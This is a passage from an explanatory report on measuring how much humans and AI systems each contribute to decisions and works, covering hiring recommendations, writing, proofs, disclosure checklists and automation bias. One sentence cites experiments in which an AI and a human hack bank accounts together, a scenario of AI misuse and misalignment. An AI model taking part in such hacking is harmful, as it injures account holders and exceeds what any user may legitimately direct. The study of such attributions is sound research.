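The answer also depends on which facts the analyst includes. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first. If the description covers only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children count as causes. If it also covers whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy has zero.

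The rubber-stamping recruiter resembles Billy. Suppose the recruiter would have rejected the candidate after reading the file, but clicked "confirm" without reading it. The recruiter's own judgement would have been enough for a rejection, but the recruiter never used it. The judgement gets a degree of zero if the description includes this fact, and 1/2 if it doesn't. If the description covers only the final click, the recruiter gets a degree of 1 for every file, because the click always determines what the candidate receives.

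This measure seems to match intuition fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, reports experiments in which the measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual did. This suggests that readers will understand the measure, but not that it measures what a rejected candidate wants to know.

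### Measuring influence by unpredictability

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's contribution by how uncertain the result remains to someone who already knows what the machine did, rather than by what the person would have done alone. The person contributed nothing that distinguishes one case from another if the machine's output always determines the result, and contributed everything if the output doesn't help predict the result.

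They measure uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. The entropy of a fair coin toss is 1 bit, and the entropy of a certain result is 0. If Z is the final result and Y is the machine's output, the person's responsibility is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the total entropy of the result and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. For the recruiter's files, the calculation goes like this:

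1. The results are 38% rejections and 62% interviews. Their entropy is −(0.38 × log₂ 0.38 + 0.62 × log₂ 0.62), or about 0.958 bits.
2. When the system recommends an interview, the candidate always gets one, so no uncertainty remains.
3. When the system recommends a rejection, the candidate gets an interview 5% of the time. The entropy of a 5% chance is about 0.286 bits.
4. The system recommends rejection for 40% of candidates, so the average remaining entropy is 0.4 × 0.286, or about 0.115 bits.
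5. Dividing 0.115 by 0.958 gives about 0.12, or 12%.

The 12% is a share of the uncertainty about the results, not of the candidates. The recruiter changed 2% of the files, but the share of uncertainty is higher because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare exceptions.

If the recruiter were replaced by someone who overturned the same 5% of the system's rejections, but at random and without reading anything, the results would still split 38% to 62% and the score would still be 12%. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the calculation needs only the distributions of the variables. The random reviewer would influence the results, since about 20 candidates would get an interview they would otherwise have missed, but none of that influence would come from judging the applications.

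A recruiter who reversed every recommendation would change all 1,000 results but score zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the result perfectly. The measure therefore tracks how unpredictable a person makes the results, which is only loosely related to how many results the person changes.

The formula also assumes that people behave consistently over time. If the recruiter made all 20 overrides in the morning and clicked "confirm" all afternoon, the 12% would describe both halves of the day poorly. Douer and Meyer advise caution with their scores when behaviour changes in this way.

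Despite these problems, the model is useful for judging a process before anyone uses it. Douer and Meyer apply it to a person and a machine that must each tell targets from harmless objects. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling them apart, a rational person's responsibility falls below 20%, even if that person has the final say on every case. It rises again if the person weighs the possible mistakes very differently from the way the machine was set up to weigh them, because the person then has a reason to rely on the machine less. For example, a recruiter who cares most about not missing good candidates should rely less on a system designed mainly to avoid wasted interviews.

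### Actual and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students acted as quality inspectors, deciding whether rectangles on a screen represented intact or defective items. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified the item. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. All of them worked with both a weaker system, which classified about 69% of items correctly, and a stronger one, which classified about 87% correctly.

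The researchers used the entropy formula to calculate how much each student had actually contributed, then compared this with what a perfectly rational person would have contributed. In three of the four combinations, the two averages were within 13 percentage points of each other. The exception was the students who had the hard task and the stronger system. A rational person would have had a responsibility of 12%, but theirs averaged 46%. A second experiment, with 30 other students, repeated this condition and found 43%. (The match with two of the recruiter's percentages is a coincidence.)

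These students overestimated their own ability and relied too little on the system. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the coloured square, so their extra influence made the results worse.

The students also rated how much they had relied on each system. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.943 with average measured responsibility. This is encouraging, but six group averages can correlate strongly even if individual students badly misjudge their own contributions. Further analysis suggested that the students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, while recruiters rarely get such feedback.

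### The recruiter who reads carefully and agrees

A recruiter who reads all 1,000 files and agrees with the system every time changes no results and has an entropy score of zero, just like one who clicks "confirm" 1,000 times without reading any. The Shapley value is also the same for both if they would have made the same decisions on their own.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer a measure that can. They point out that nobody can calculate the entropy score for a single past decision, because one case doesn't reveal how often each result occurs. They look instead at the information behind the decision, using three estimates of the probability that, say, a candidate is suitable:

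- one from the machine's output alone;
- one from what the person found out alone;
- one from both together.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The person's share is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the combined estimate and the machine's, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between the combined estimate and the person's. If the combined estimate is the same as the machine's, the person's share is zero. If the person's evidence and the machine's output separately lead to the same estimate, the share is one half.

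The rubber-stamping recruiter gathered no information, so their share is zero. The careful recruiter, whose reading pointed to the same conclusion as the score, gets about one half. This difference matters to a candidate who asks, "Did anyone read my application?" However, the measure assumes that people combine their information rationally, so a recruiter who read the file attentively and then let the score override it would get the same credit as one who weighed both.

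Douer and Meyer add a separate score for whether the person's action was reasonable, given the information available and how bad each mistake would be. In their example, an alert system flags a problem. The probability of a problem is 72% based on the alert alone, 1% based on the operator's own observation, and 8% based on both. The operator dismisses the alert, but there really was a problem. The operator's share of the information is 79%, and the action gets the top score for reasonableness even though it was wrong.

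The reasonableness score would also identify the random reviewer, who would often overturn rejections that the evidence clearly supported. It would be difficult to use on recruiters, because somebody would have to quantify what a covering letter suggests about a candidate.

### The veto that nobody uses

Suppose the company changes the process so that the system's rejections go out automatically unless the recruiter stops them. The recruiter watches the list and never stops one. Measures that compare recommendations with results would put the recruiter's influence at zero.

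This arrangement is close to what Baum and Laux mean by human oversight, in which a person can intervene to reduce a system's risks without being a necessary step in every decision. Whether the person is a necessary step matters for assigning duties, but it matters less for influence. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person who must approve each action and a person who can only stop it get the same score if they make the same choices. The model leaves out time pressure, which could make stopping a rejection harder than declining to approve it.

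Other definitions of responsibility give the opposite answer. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) treats someone as responsible for an outcome if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. By that definition, a recruiter with a working veto was responsible for all 400 rejections. The recruiter changed none of the results but could have changed every rejection, and a statement that the process was "subject to human control" could refer to either fact.

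*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that an overseer needs both the causal power to intervene and the understanding to recognise when to do so. The button gives the recruiter that power, but a recruiter who sees only a list of names and scores has no way of knowing when to press it, and so has no real capacity to intervene.

People's sense of responsibility also depends on what they can do. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, found that participants felt less responsible when the interface offered them one action than when it offered two, four or six. It found no significant difference between two, four and six. A recruiter whose only option is "confirm" cannot influence anything, so feeling less responsible would be accurate. But *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which studied how observers assign responsibility for a legal decision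 made with AI, notes that such judgements also reflect a person's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent errors. There may therefore be good reason to hold a recruiter responsible for not using a veto, even if the unused veto is not evidence that the recruiter influenced anything.

### The manager who only set the threshold

A hiring system recommends rejecting everyone who scores below 50 because a manager chose that number. The manager has never opened an application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of role "over the loop," meaning that the person sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and notices harm to individuals late.

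Suppose a threshold of 40 would have produced 250 recommended rejections instead of 400. By choosing 50, the manager changed 150 recommendations, while the recruiter overrode 20. The manager probably influenced more candidates' results than anyone else in the process, but a report about "human review" would leave the manager out.

The entropy measure also leaves out the manager. In Douer and Meyer's weapons example, the threshold is part of the machine's programming, so its effects count as the machine's. Counting the manager's threshold as human input wouldn't help, because it was 50 for every candidate, and a constant has no entropy.

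The Shapley value can include the manager, but the result is odd because the recruiter's share rises even though nobody in the process did anything differently. For example, if a candidate scores 45 and the recruiter would also have rejected them, the system and the recruiter each get half when they are the only parties. Suppose the manager is then counted separately, and the system can't reject anyone without a threshold. The recruiter can still reject the candidate alone, but the manager and the system can do so only together. Of the six possible orders of arrival, the recruiter is decisive in four, the manager in one and the system in one, so the recruiter's share rises from one half to two thirds.

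Intuition is an unreliable guide to who deserves the credit. In experiments about an AI and a human hacking bank accounts, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out.

The manager's influence also depends on which alternative the choice is compared with. Choosing a threshold of 50 instead of 49 may have affected only a handful of people. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines the blameworthiness of an action relative to a specific alternative action. A company could also specify the alternative by writing "we rejected applicants below 50, and 150 of them would have passed at 40".

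### The candidates the recruiter never saw

In a different process, the system shows the recruiter only the 100 applications it scored highest, in no particular order, and the recruiter chooses 20 people to interview. The recruiter could truthfully report that they personally chose every interviewee.

If the calculation covers only the 100 visible applications, the entropy measure assigns the recruiter 100% of the responsibility. All 100 have the same machine output, "shortlisted", so that output doesn't help predict which 20 will succeed. If the calculation covers all 1,000 applicants, the figure falls to about 51%. The recruiter had no influence on the outcome for the 900 people whose applications they never saw.

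This difficulty doesn't arise in Douer and Meyer's weapons example because they assume that the system detects every object in its vicinity. A shortlist is meant to keep most applications away from the recruiter, so anyone measuring the recruiter's influence has to decide whether to count the candidates the recruiter never sees. Those candidates should clearly count when the report is for one of them.

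### Which percentage to report

In the original process, where the recruiter sees all 1,000 files, each of these figures is a correct answer to some question about the recruiter's part:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0% | Rejected candidates for whom the recruiter changed the system's recommendation |
| 2% | All candidates for whom the recruiter changed it |
| 5% | Recommended rejections that the recruiter overturned |
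| 12% | Uncertainty about the result that remains once the recommendation is known |
| 17% | Files on which the two would have differed and the recruiter's view prevailed |
| 46% | The recruiter's Shapley share over all files |

The machine's 10% is a separate figure, and it relates more directly than any of these to the concern behind Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision.

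A company trying to impress a candidate could cite the 46%, and a critic could cite the 0%. "Human contribution: 12%" would be no better, because nobody could check it without knowing what the company had compared. A report therefore has to state what it compares and which group of people it covers.

The company could write to the rejected candidate: "The system recommended rejecting your application, as it did for 400 of 1,000 applicants. A recruiter could overturn these recommendations and did so for 20 people, but not for you." Anyone with the recommendations and the final results could check these numbers. The statement leaves out whether the recruiter would have invited this candidate without the system's score. The company would have to estimate that.

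## Who contributed what to a text, a program or a proof

A recruiter's decision about a candidate has only two possible results, so it is at least clear what the recruiter could have changed. This is less clear for a job advert that the recruiter writes with a language model. Suppose the recruiter wants someone who can work on Saturdays, the model proposes the headings, the recruiter rewrites the opening, and the model then polishes the whole text. Each sentence may have a different origin, and one party's idea may appear in the other's words.

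A useful report has to identify which parts came from the human and which from the model. Asking whether the advert would have been different without the recruiter or without the model doesn't help much, because the answer to both is almost always yes. Researchers have tried to measure each contribution by counting words, information, edits or requirements, and the results can differ widely for the same piece of work.

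### Counting words

The simplest approach is to record who typed what. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, asked 77 US college students to write an essay about machines replacing human labour. The students could use a built-in version of ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. The editor logged every keystroke and every passage they pasted from ChatGPT, which gave the researchers four numbers for each essay:

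- HA, the words the student added;
- HD, the words the student wrote and later deleted;
- GP, the words the student pasted from ChatGPT;
- GD, the pasted words the student later deleted.

The Human Contribution Ratio (HCR) is the share of the final text that the student typed:

HCR = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

The Human Edit Ratio (HER) is the student's share of all the adding and deleting along the way. Only pasting counts as ChatGPT's work:

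HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

The two ratios can differ sharply. Suppose the recruiter writes a 300-word advert, asks the model to improve it, deletes the original and pastes in the model's 300-word version. HA, HD and GP are all 300, and GD is 0. The HCR is 0/300, or 0%, because the recruiter typed none of the final words. The HER is 600/900, or 67%. If the recruiter had pasted in an advert that the model wrote from scratch, both ratios would be 0%.

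The HER therefore counts work that has disappeared from the final text, but it also counts work that never mattered. If a recruiter pastes in a 300-word advert, types 600 words of notes underneath and then deletes the notes, the HER is 1,200/1,500, or 80%.

Most of the students' essays had an HCR close to 0 or 1, which means that students usually submitted either their own words or ChatGPT's. Most HERs were above 0.75, with a small group near 0. Jelson and colleagues used the two ratios to sort the students into four groups:

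| Group | Students | Average HCR | Average HER | Typical process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Wrote almost everything themselves |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Combined their own text with pasted text |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 | Wrote a draft, then replaced it with ChatGPT's text |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Pasted in an essay that ChatGPT had written |

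The Drafters and the Vibe Writers both submitted essays made up mostly of ChatGPT's words, so a teacher who saw only the essays could easily miss the difference between the two groups.

Even full logs of typing and pasting don't show where an argument came from. One Lead Author took ideas from ChatGPT's answer to the essay question and then wrote the essay alone. One Collaborator adopted ChatGPT's position and made only small edits to its text. Two of the researchers, who teach writing-intensive courses, watched a replay of the Collaborator's session and concluded that ChatGPT was the primary author.

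The sizes of the four groups may not apply elsewhere, because the students wrote one short, ungraded essay and used GPT-3.5, a very old version of ChatGPT. The problem with ideas would remain with any model, because a student who rewords a good argument from the model gets full credit for it.

### Counting information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, instead ask how much of a text's content the person's input accounts for. Their measure relies on the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any text. The less probable a text is, the more information it contains:

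I(y) = −log p(y)

where y is the text. Let x be what the person gave the model, such as an instruction or a draft. I(y | x) is the information that remains in the text for someone who has already seen x. The person's contribution is the proportion that x removes:

(I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

Suppose an advert contains 1,000 bits of information. If the recruiter wrote only "write an advert for a shop assistant", 850 bits might remain once we account for that instruction, and the recruiter's contribution would be 15%. If the recruiter supplied a full draft for the model to polish, perhaps only 100 bits would remain, and the contribution would be 90%. These numbers are invented, but Xie and colleagues got similar ones from two real conversations: 16.14% for a creative writing request and 92.86% for an editing request.

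The recruiter who supplied the full draft would have an HCR of 0% after pasting in the polished version. Both figures are correct, because the model produced all the final words and the recruiter supplied most of the information in them.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues had models write news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents from a full text, a summary, a title or just a subject. The measured human contribution fell as the models were given less text. The researchers also showed people 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which had more human contribution. The answers matched the measure's ranking in 95.93% of cases. However, the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, and most disagreements involved pairs with closer scores. The test also shows only that the ranking is sensible, not that a particular score, such as 16%,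 is accurate.

"Information" has a narrow meaning here, and Xie and colleagues warn against equating it with creativity or originality. A recruiter gets no credit for carefully choosing the best of 20 generated adverts, but does get credit for everything in a competitor's advert that they paste into the prompt.

### Edits that are not about wording

Some works have parts that a word count can't capture. Audio description is spoken narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening in a video. An editor can change the words, when the narration plays, whether the video pauses for it, and whose voice delivers it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that covers all four.

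The index estimates how much of each narration clip in the AI's draft survived editing. Text and timing each have a weight of 45%, and pausing and voice have 5% each, so if an editor only makes the video pause for a clip, 95% of that clip still counts as the AI's. The text score combines literal wording (50%), meaning (40%) and style (10%). The index averages all clips, weighted by length, counting deleted clips as fully lost and new clips as fully human. The human's share is 100% minus this average.

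Suppose an editor receives a 200-word AI draft, deletes half of it and leaves the rest alone. All three of these results are correct:

- The HCR is 0%, because the editor wrote none of the remaining words.
- The HER is 100/300, or 33%, because the AI added 200 words and the editor deleted 100.
- The audio description index is 50%, because half of the draft is gone.

Do and colleagues had 30 beginners edit two kinds of AI drafts, one from a basic prompt and the other from a system that followed professional guidelines. The average human share was 33% for the basic drafts and 7% for the better ones. The better drafts needed less work, so the lower share doesn't mean that people edited them less carefully, and it may reflect the quality of the drafts more than the people editing them.

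A small human share can also include the most important edit. In the AI's draft description of an origami video, the instruction was to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected this. The correction changed a single number, so it barely affected the index, but without it a listener would have folded the paper wrongly. In contrast, editors deleted 664 clips from the basic drafts, 83% of which repeated nearby descriptions. Those deletions greatly increased the human share but required little judgement.

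The index tracks effort to some extent. Its correlation with the time people spent was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a simple count of changed characters. That is a small improvement for a measure with seven weights that the researchers had to choose.

### Tracing who decided what

A student might type every word of an essay whose central argument came from an AI system. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, use this example to argue that measures of the finished text miss who shaped its goals. Their method, CoTrace, analyses the conversation between the person and the AI system. A language model acts as the judge and carries out most of the work:

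1. **Find the actions.** The judge breaks the conversation into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. It identifies the results the two parties are working towards and labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither.
2. **Find the requirements.** A requirement is a condition that the result either meets or doesn't, such as "the advert must say that the job includes Saturdays". The judge records who created, revised or deleted each one.
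3. **Link actions to requirements.** An action has direct influence if it states or changes the requirement, and indirect influence if it only provides context that leads someone to think of it. Direct links score 4 or 5, and indirect links score 1 to 3.
4. **Add up the scores.** This gives each party a total for shaping and a total for executing.

In symbols, the contribution of speaker p in role ρ to requirement r is

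M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers every action a that p performed in that role, and I(a → r) is the strength of the link. Adding up over all the requirements gives the contribution to the whole result.

Suppose the model asks the recruiter whether the job involves weekend work, and the recruiter replies that Saturdays are compulsory. The judge might give the recruiter's reply a direct score of 5 and the model's question an indirect score of 2. If the judge labels both as shaping, the recruiter gets 5/7, or 71%, of the shaping credit for this requirement, and the model gets 29%. The model then writes the sentence about Saturdays, so it gets all of the execution credit.

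Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, models accounted for 11–26% of the shaping and 96–99% of the execution. The models' share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely set the overall aim, but they created 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In programming, they often introduced technical constraints and correctness checks that users rarely mentioned. A programmer could truthfully say "I decided what the program should do" even if the model had decided how the program should handle most errors.

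These shares also depend on how people use the model. In simulated conversations where a second model played the user, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the user was deliberately vague. In another comparison, assistants that had to send a message before using a tool created 43% of the requirements, and those that didn't have to created 25%. The assistants that sent fewer messages may have made just as many choices, because CoTrace counts only requirements stated in words.

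### An AI system that reads the transcript

In CoTrace, GPT-5.2 made most of the judgements by reading conversations between people and chatbots from several companies. It worked from the text, as a human referee could, and anyone with the same transcript could check its answers. This differs from introspection, in which a model would report on its own internal workings while it produced the text, because a transcript contains no record of those workings.

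The same is true if the model helped write the advert and the recruiter asks it who first mentioned Saturdays. The model can look this up in the conversation without knowing why it wrote what it did.

Reading the transcript has its own limits. One participant in Kim and colleagues' user study, who had used the chatbot's suggestions as a template and chosen among them, complained that CoTrace gave no credit for this mental work. The transcript also shows only that the model asked about weekends before the recruiter answered. The recruiter may have been about to mention Saturdays anyway.

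To check the judge's accuracy, one of the researchers reviewed samples from 37 conversations. The judge was right about 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These percentages cover only what the judge extracted, so they don't show how many requirements it missed. In six of the nine incorrect influence labels, the judge credited the wrong party. For example, a user would state a broad goal, the model would derive a specific requirement from it, and the judge would mainly credit the user.

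Kim and colleagues also tested what would happen if the judge made many more mistakes. When they introduced random errors at a rate of 30%, people still dominated the shaping and models the execution in every trial. This supports the overall pattern, but random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of conversations. A judge that consistently favoured one party would distort every result in the same direction.

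Comparisons with other judges suggest this is a real risk. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two open-weight Llama models. They matched the requirements that different judges found and checked whether the judges linked them to the same actions. The average overlap with GPT-5.2 was 70% for Claude, 56% for the larger Llama and 28% for the smaller one. The smaller Llama also found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

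The judges agreed more when they all received GPT-5.2's list of requirements and only had to label the influences. The researchers used each judge's labels to rank the conversations by the user's share of the shaping. The correlation with GPT-5.2's ranking was 0.84 for Claude, 0.82 for the larger Llama and 0.63 for the smaller one. Capable judges seem fairly good at telling which of two people contributed more, at least if they agree on what to count. A specific percentage for one person is much less trustworthy, and it means little unless the judge is named.

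### What people did with the analysis

In the user study, ten people each planned a one-day trip with a chatbot. They rated their own contribution and the chatbot's on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated both again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. On average, they lowered the rating of their own part in executing the plan by 1.8 points and raised the chatbot's by 0.5.

Their ratings for shaping the goals changed by an average of one point, but some rose and others fell, leaving a net rise of 0.2. The analysis therefore didn't simply persuade everyone that the chatbot had done more than they thought. Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had helped them notice something new. One agreed with the finished plan but said they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

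Kim and colleagues conclude that people had misjudged their own contributions. That is plausible, but the study can't show how much of the change in their ratings was a correction. Participants saw CoTrace's numbers before giving their second ratings, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced them. The study had no comparison group that saw a deliberately wrong analysis, which might have changed people's ratings just as much.

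Even an accurate analysis of who contributed what does not determine how much each contribution is worth. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used AI for an assignment. The reviewers saw broadly the same patterns of use, but one gave the first student a mark of 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100.

### The case against percentages

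In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) examine recent AI-assisted proofs in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They conclude that stating in a paper what percentage of the work came from humans would be extremely difficult and unnecessary.

A percentage for the human's share of a work has no stable meaning unless the measure is specified. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can produce very different figures. For example, an AI system may supply a lemma, a small result used in a larger proof. The lemma might take up half a page of a 40-page paper and still be what made the theorem possible.

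The other reason is that contributions depend on each other. A mathematician may simplify a problem so that an AI system can prove a lemma, which allows the mathematician to complete the proof. The Shapley value can't divide the credit, because nobody knows what each would have proved alone.

The argument about meaning doesn't rule out all percentages. "The recruiter typed 40% of the words in this advert" is clear and could be checked against a log. Shortening it to "40% human" can mislead, because readers will probably assume it refers to ideas or effort. The argument about dependence is harder to answer, because even a carefully defined percentage implies that the parts can be separated.

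Tian and Narayanan recommend describing a work's significant components and saying who developed each one. One of their examples is a paper on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a one-bit summary of some data can reveal about a noisy copy of that data. AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under the authors' high-level direction. For an extension to summaries of several bits, the authors directed the investigation, chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence. A single figure for the human contribution to the whole paper would misdescribe both parts.

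The same approach works for the job advert. The company could write, "The recruiter decided the duties and working hours. A language model drafted the text, and the recruiter rewrote the opening and checked the pay." Explaining what a percentage meant would take about as many words, and each of these statements is specific enough to be true or false.

### Grading each stage

Descriptions in words are hard to compare across many papers, so Tian and Narayanan also propose a set of grades for each stage of the research:

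| Stage | Grades |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Human-formulated; AI-refined; AI-originated |
| Finding the solution | Direct prompting; interactive collaboration; automated search or agents |
| Checking the reasoning | Unchecked; checked by the authors; checked by an independent expert; checked by proof software |
| Writing the explanation | Led by AI; AI draft revised by the authors; led by humans |

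A separate scale covers checking numerical calculations. The grades for finding a solution describe different ways of working, so a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that the AI system contributed more. For example, a researcher who sends one short prompt may have spent months working out what to ask.

People often confuse producing something with checking it, and keeping the stages apart prevents this. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a survey about when researchers should disclose AI use, defines high human involvement as the author providing most of the contribution and initiative while closely supervising and verifying the AI's output. With low involvement, the AI provides most of the contribution and the author checks it loosely. A researcher who has an AI system write a whole proof and then verifies every line fits neither description. Under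 Tian and Narayanan's scheme, the proof comes from the AI system and the researcher has checked it.

Tian and Narayanan applied their grading scheme to 24 results and classified every problem as human-formulated. For 11 of the results, they couldn't tell how the AI system had been used to find the solution, because the published descriptions were too vague. Many of their other grades are inferences, which they mark as such. The scheme can only organise the information that authors disclose.

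Other researchers have proposed scales of autonomy, which describe how independently an AI system worked. The levels in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) run from assistance to a closed loop, in which the system uses its own results to decide what to do next. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels by how much control people and AI systems each have. These levels can be more informative than a count of lines of code, because a programmer may approve every design choice while the AI system writes all the code, or may type most of the code while following the system's plan.

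A single level for a whole project has much the same problem as a single percentage. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, describes five levels and notes that a researcher may use several of them within one project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on developing a language model, provides some evidence of this. Nine contributors rated how autonomously AI had worked on different tasks. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which AI plans and carries out the work within goals set by humans. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was typically at level 2, so an average of level 3 would have been wrong for both groups of tasks.

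In mathematics, Google DeepMind (2026) sorts the results of its Aletheia system by how autonomously the system produced them. The most autonomous results include a paper in arithmetic geometry that the system generated without any human intervention. Researchers on the project have also proposed "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and the system worked together, and they have published full transcripts of the prompts and outputs. Readers can use the transcripts to check whether a claimed level of autonomy is justified.

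### The Agents4Science checklist

The largest trial of stage-by-stage reporting so far may be Agents4Science, a conference in October 2025 that required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe a compulsory checklist on which the human authors reported the AI's involvement in four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four categories:

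- A: at least 95% human;
- B: 50–95% human;
- C: 50–95% AI;
- D: at least 95% AI.

The conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. Authors reported category D for all four stages in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement, but the evidence is fairly weak because 14.9% is only about seven papers. The share of papers with mostly AI work in every stage (C or D throughout) was nearly the same, at 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

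Reporting each stage separately showed that people contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental designs, and AI systems did more of the analysis and writing. A single overall figure would have hidden this difference.

The checklist's categories are percentages, but the checklist doesn't specify what they measure. An author might write a complete draft and have a model rewrite it. If the percentages measure the share of final words, the writing stage belongs in category D. By Xie and colleagues' measure, which gave 92.86% for an editing request, it could belong in category B. Two honest authors who worked in the same way could therefore give nearly opposite answers.

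The authors also had an unusual incentive to play down their own part, because the conference wanted AI-led research. At most journals and conferences, the pressure is to play down the AI's part, and Bianchi and colleagues note that researchers often hide how they use AI.

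## What human reviewers do with machine recommendations

A recruiter who confirms a score usually leaves only the result, while an author who works with AI can keep the drafts and the conversation. Researchers therefore run experiments with recommendations they know to be wrong, to estimate how often people go along with a machine when they would have decided differently alone.

Many of these experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. This can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a strong candidate because of a low score. It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a recruiter might overlook an invented qualification in a high-scoring application.

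### Why people follow wrong advice

Much of the early evidence came from flight simulators. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani had airline crews decide which engine to shut down after a fire warning. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and recommended an action. With the electronic checklist, 75% of crews shut down the engine in better condition, compared with 25% with the paper one.

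Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave students a simplified flight task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that announced important events. When the computer missed an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

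These students had the correct information in front of them, so they had probably stopped looking for it. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) takes two explanations from earlier research: people assume an automated system knows better than they do, and they avoid the mental effort of checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which treated automation bias as a problem of limited attention and found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load.

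A recommendation can also act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated most of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions. The experiment can't separate anchoring from reduced search, because a radiologist who looked carefully but saw what the suggestion led them to expect would make the same mistake as one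 who barely looked.

Following the machine may also be safer for the reviewer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who override AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A recruiter who has to explain every override but no confirmations also has a reason to agree with the machine. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that incentives and repeated exposure to helpful outputs make reliance on automation "socially and cognitively rational".

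*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites evidence that accountability can also reduce automation bias. The effect probably depends on which decisions people have to justify. A recruiter who must justify every decision has a reason to read the file, but one who must justify only overrides has a reason to accept the recommendation.

Reviewers can fail to learn from experience that a system is unreliable, because their own choices can hide the evidence. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered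 without it. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

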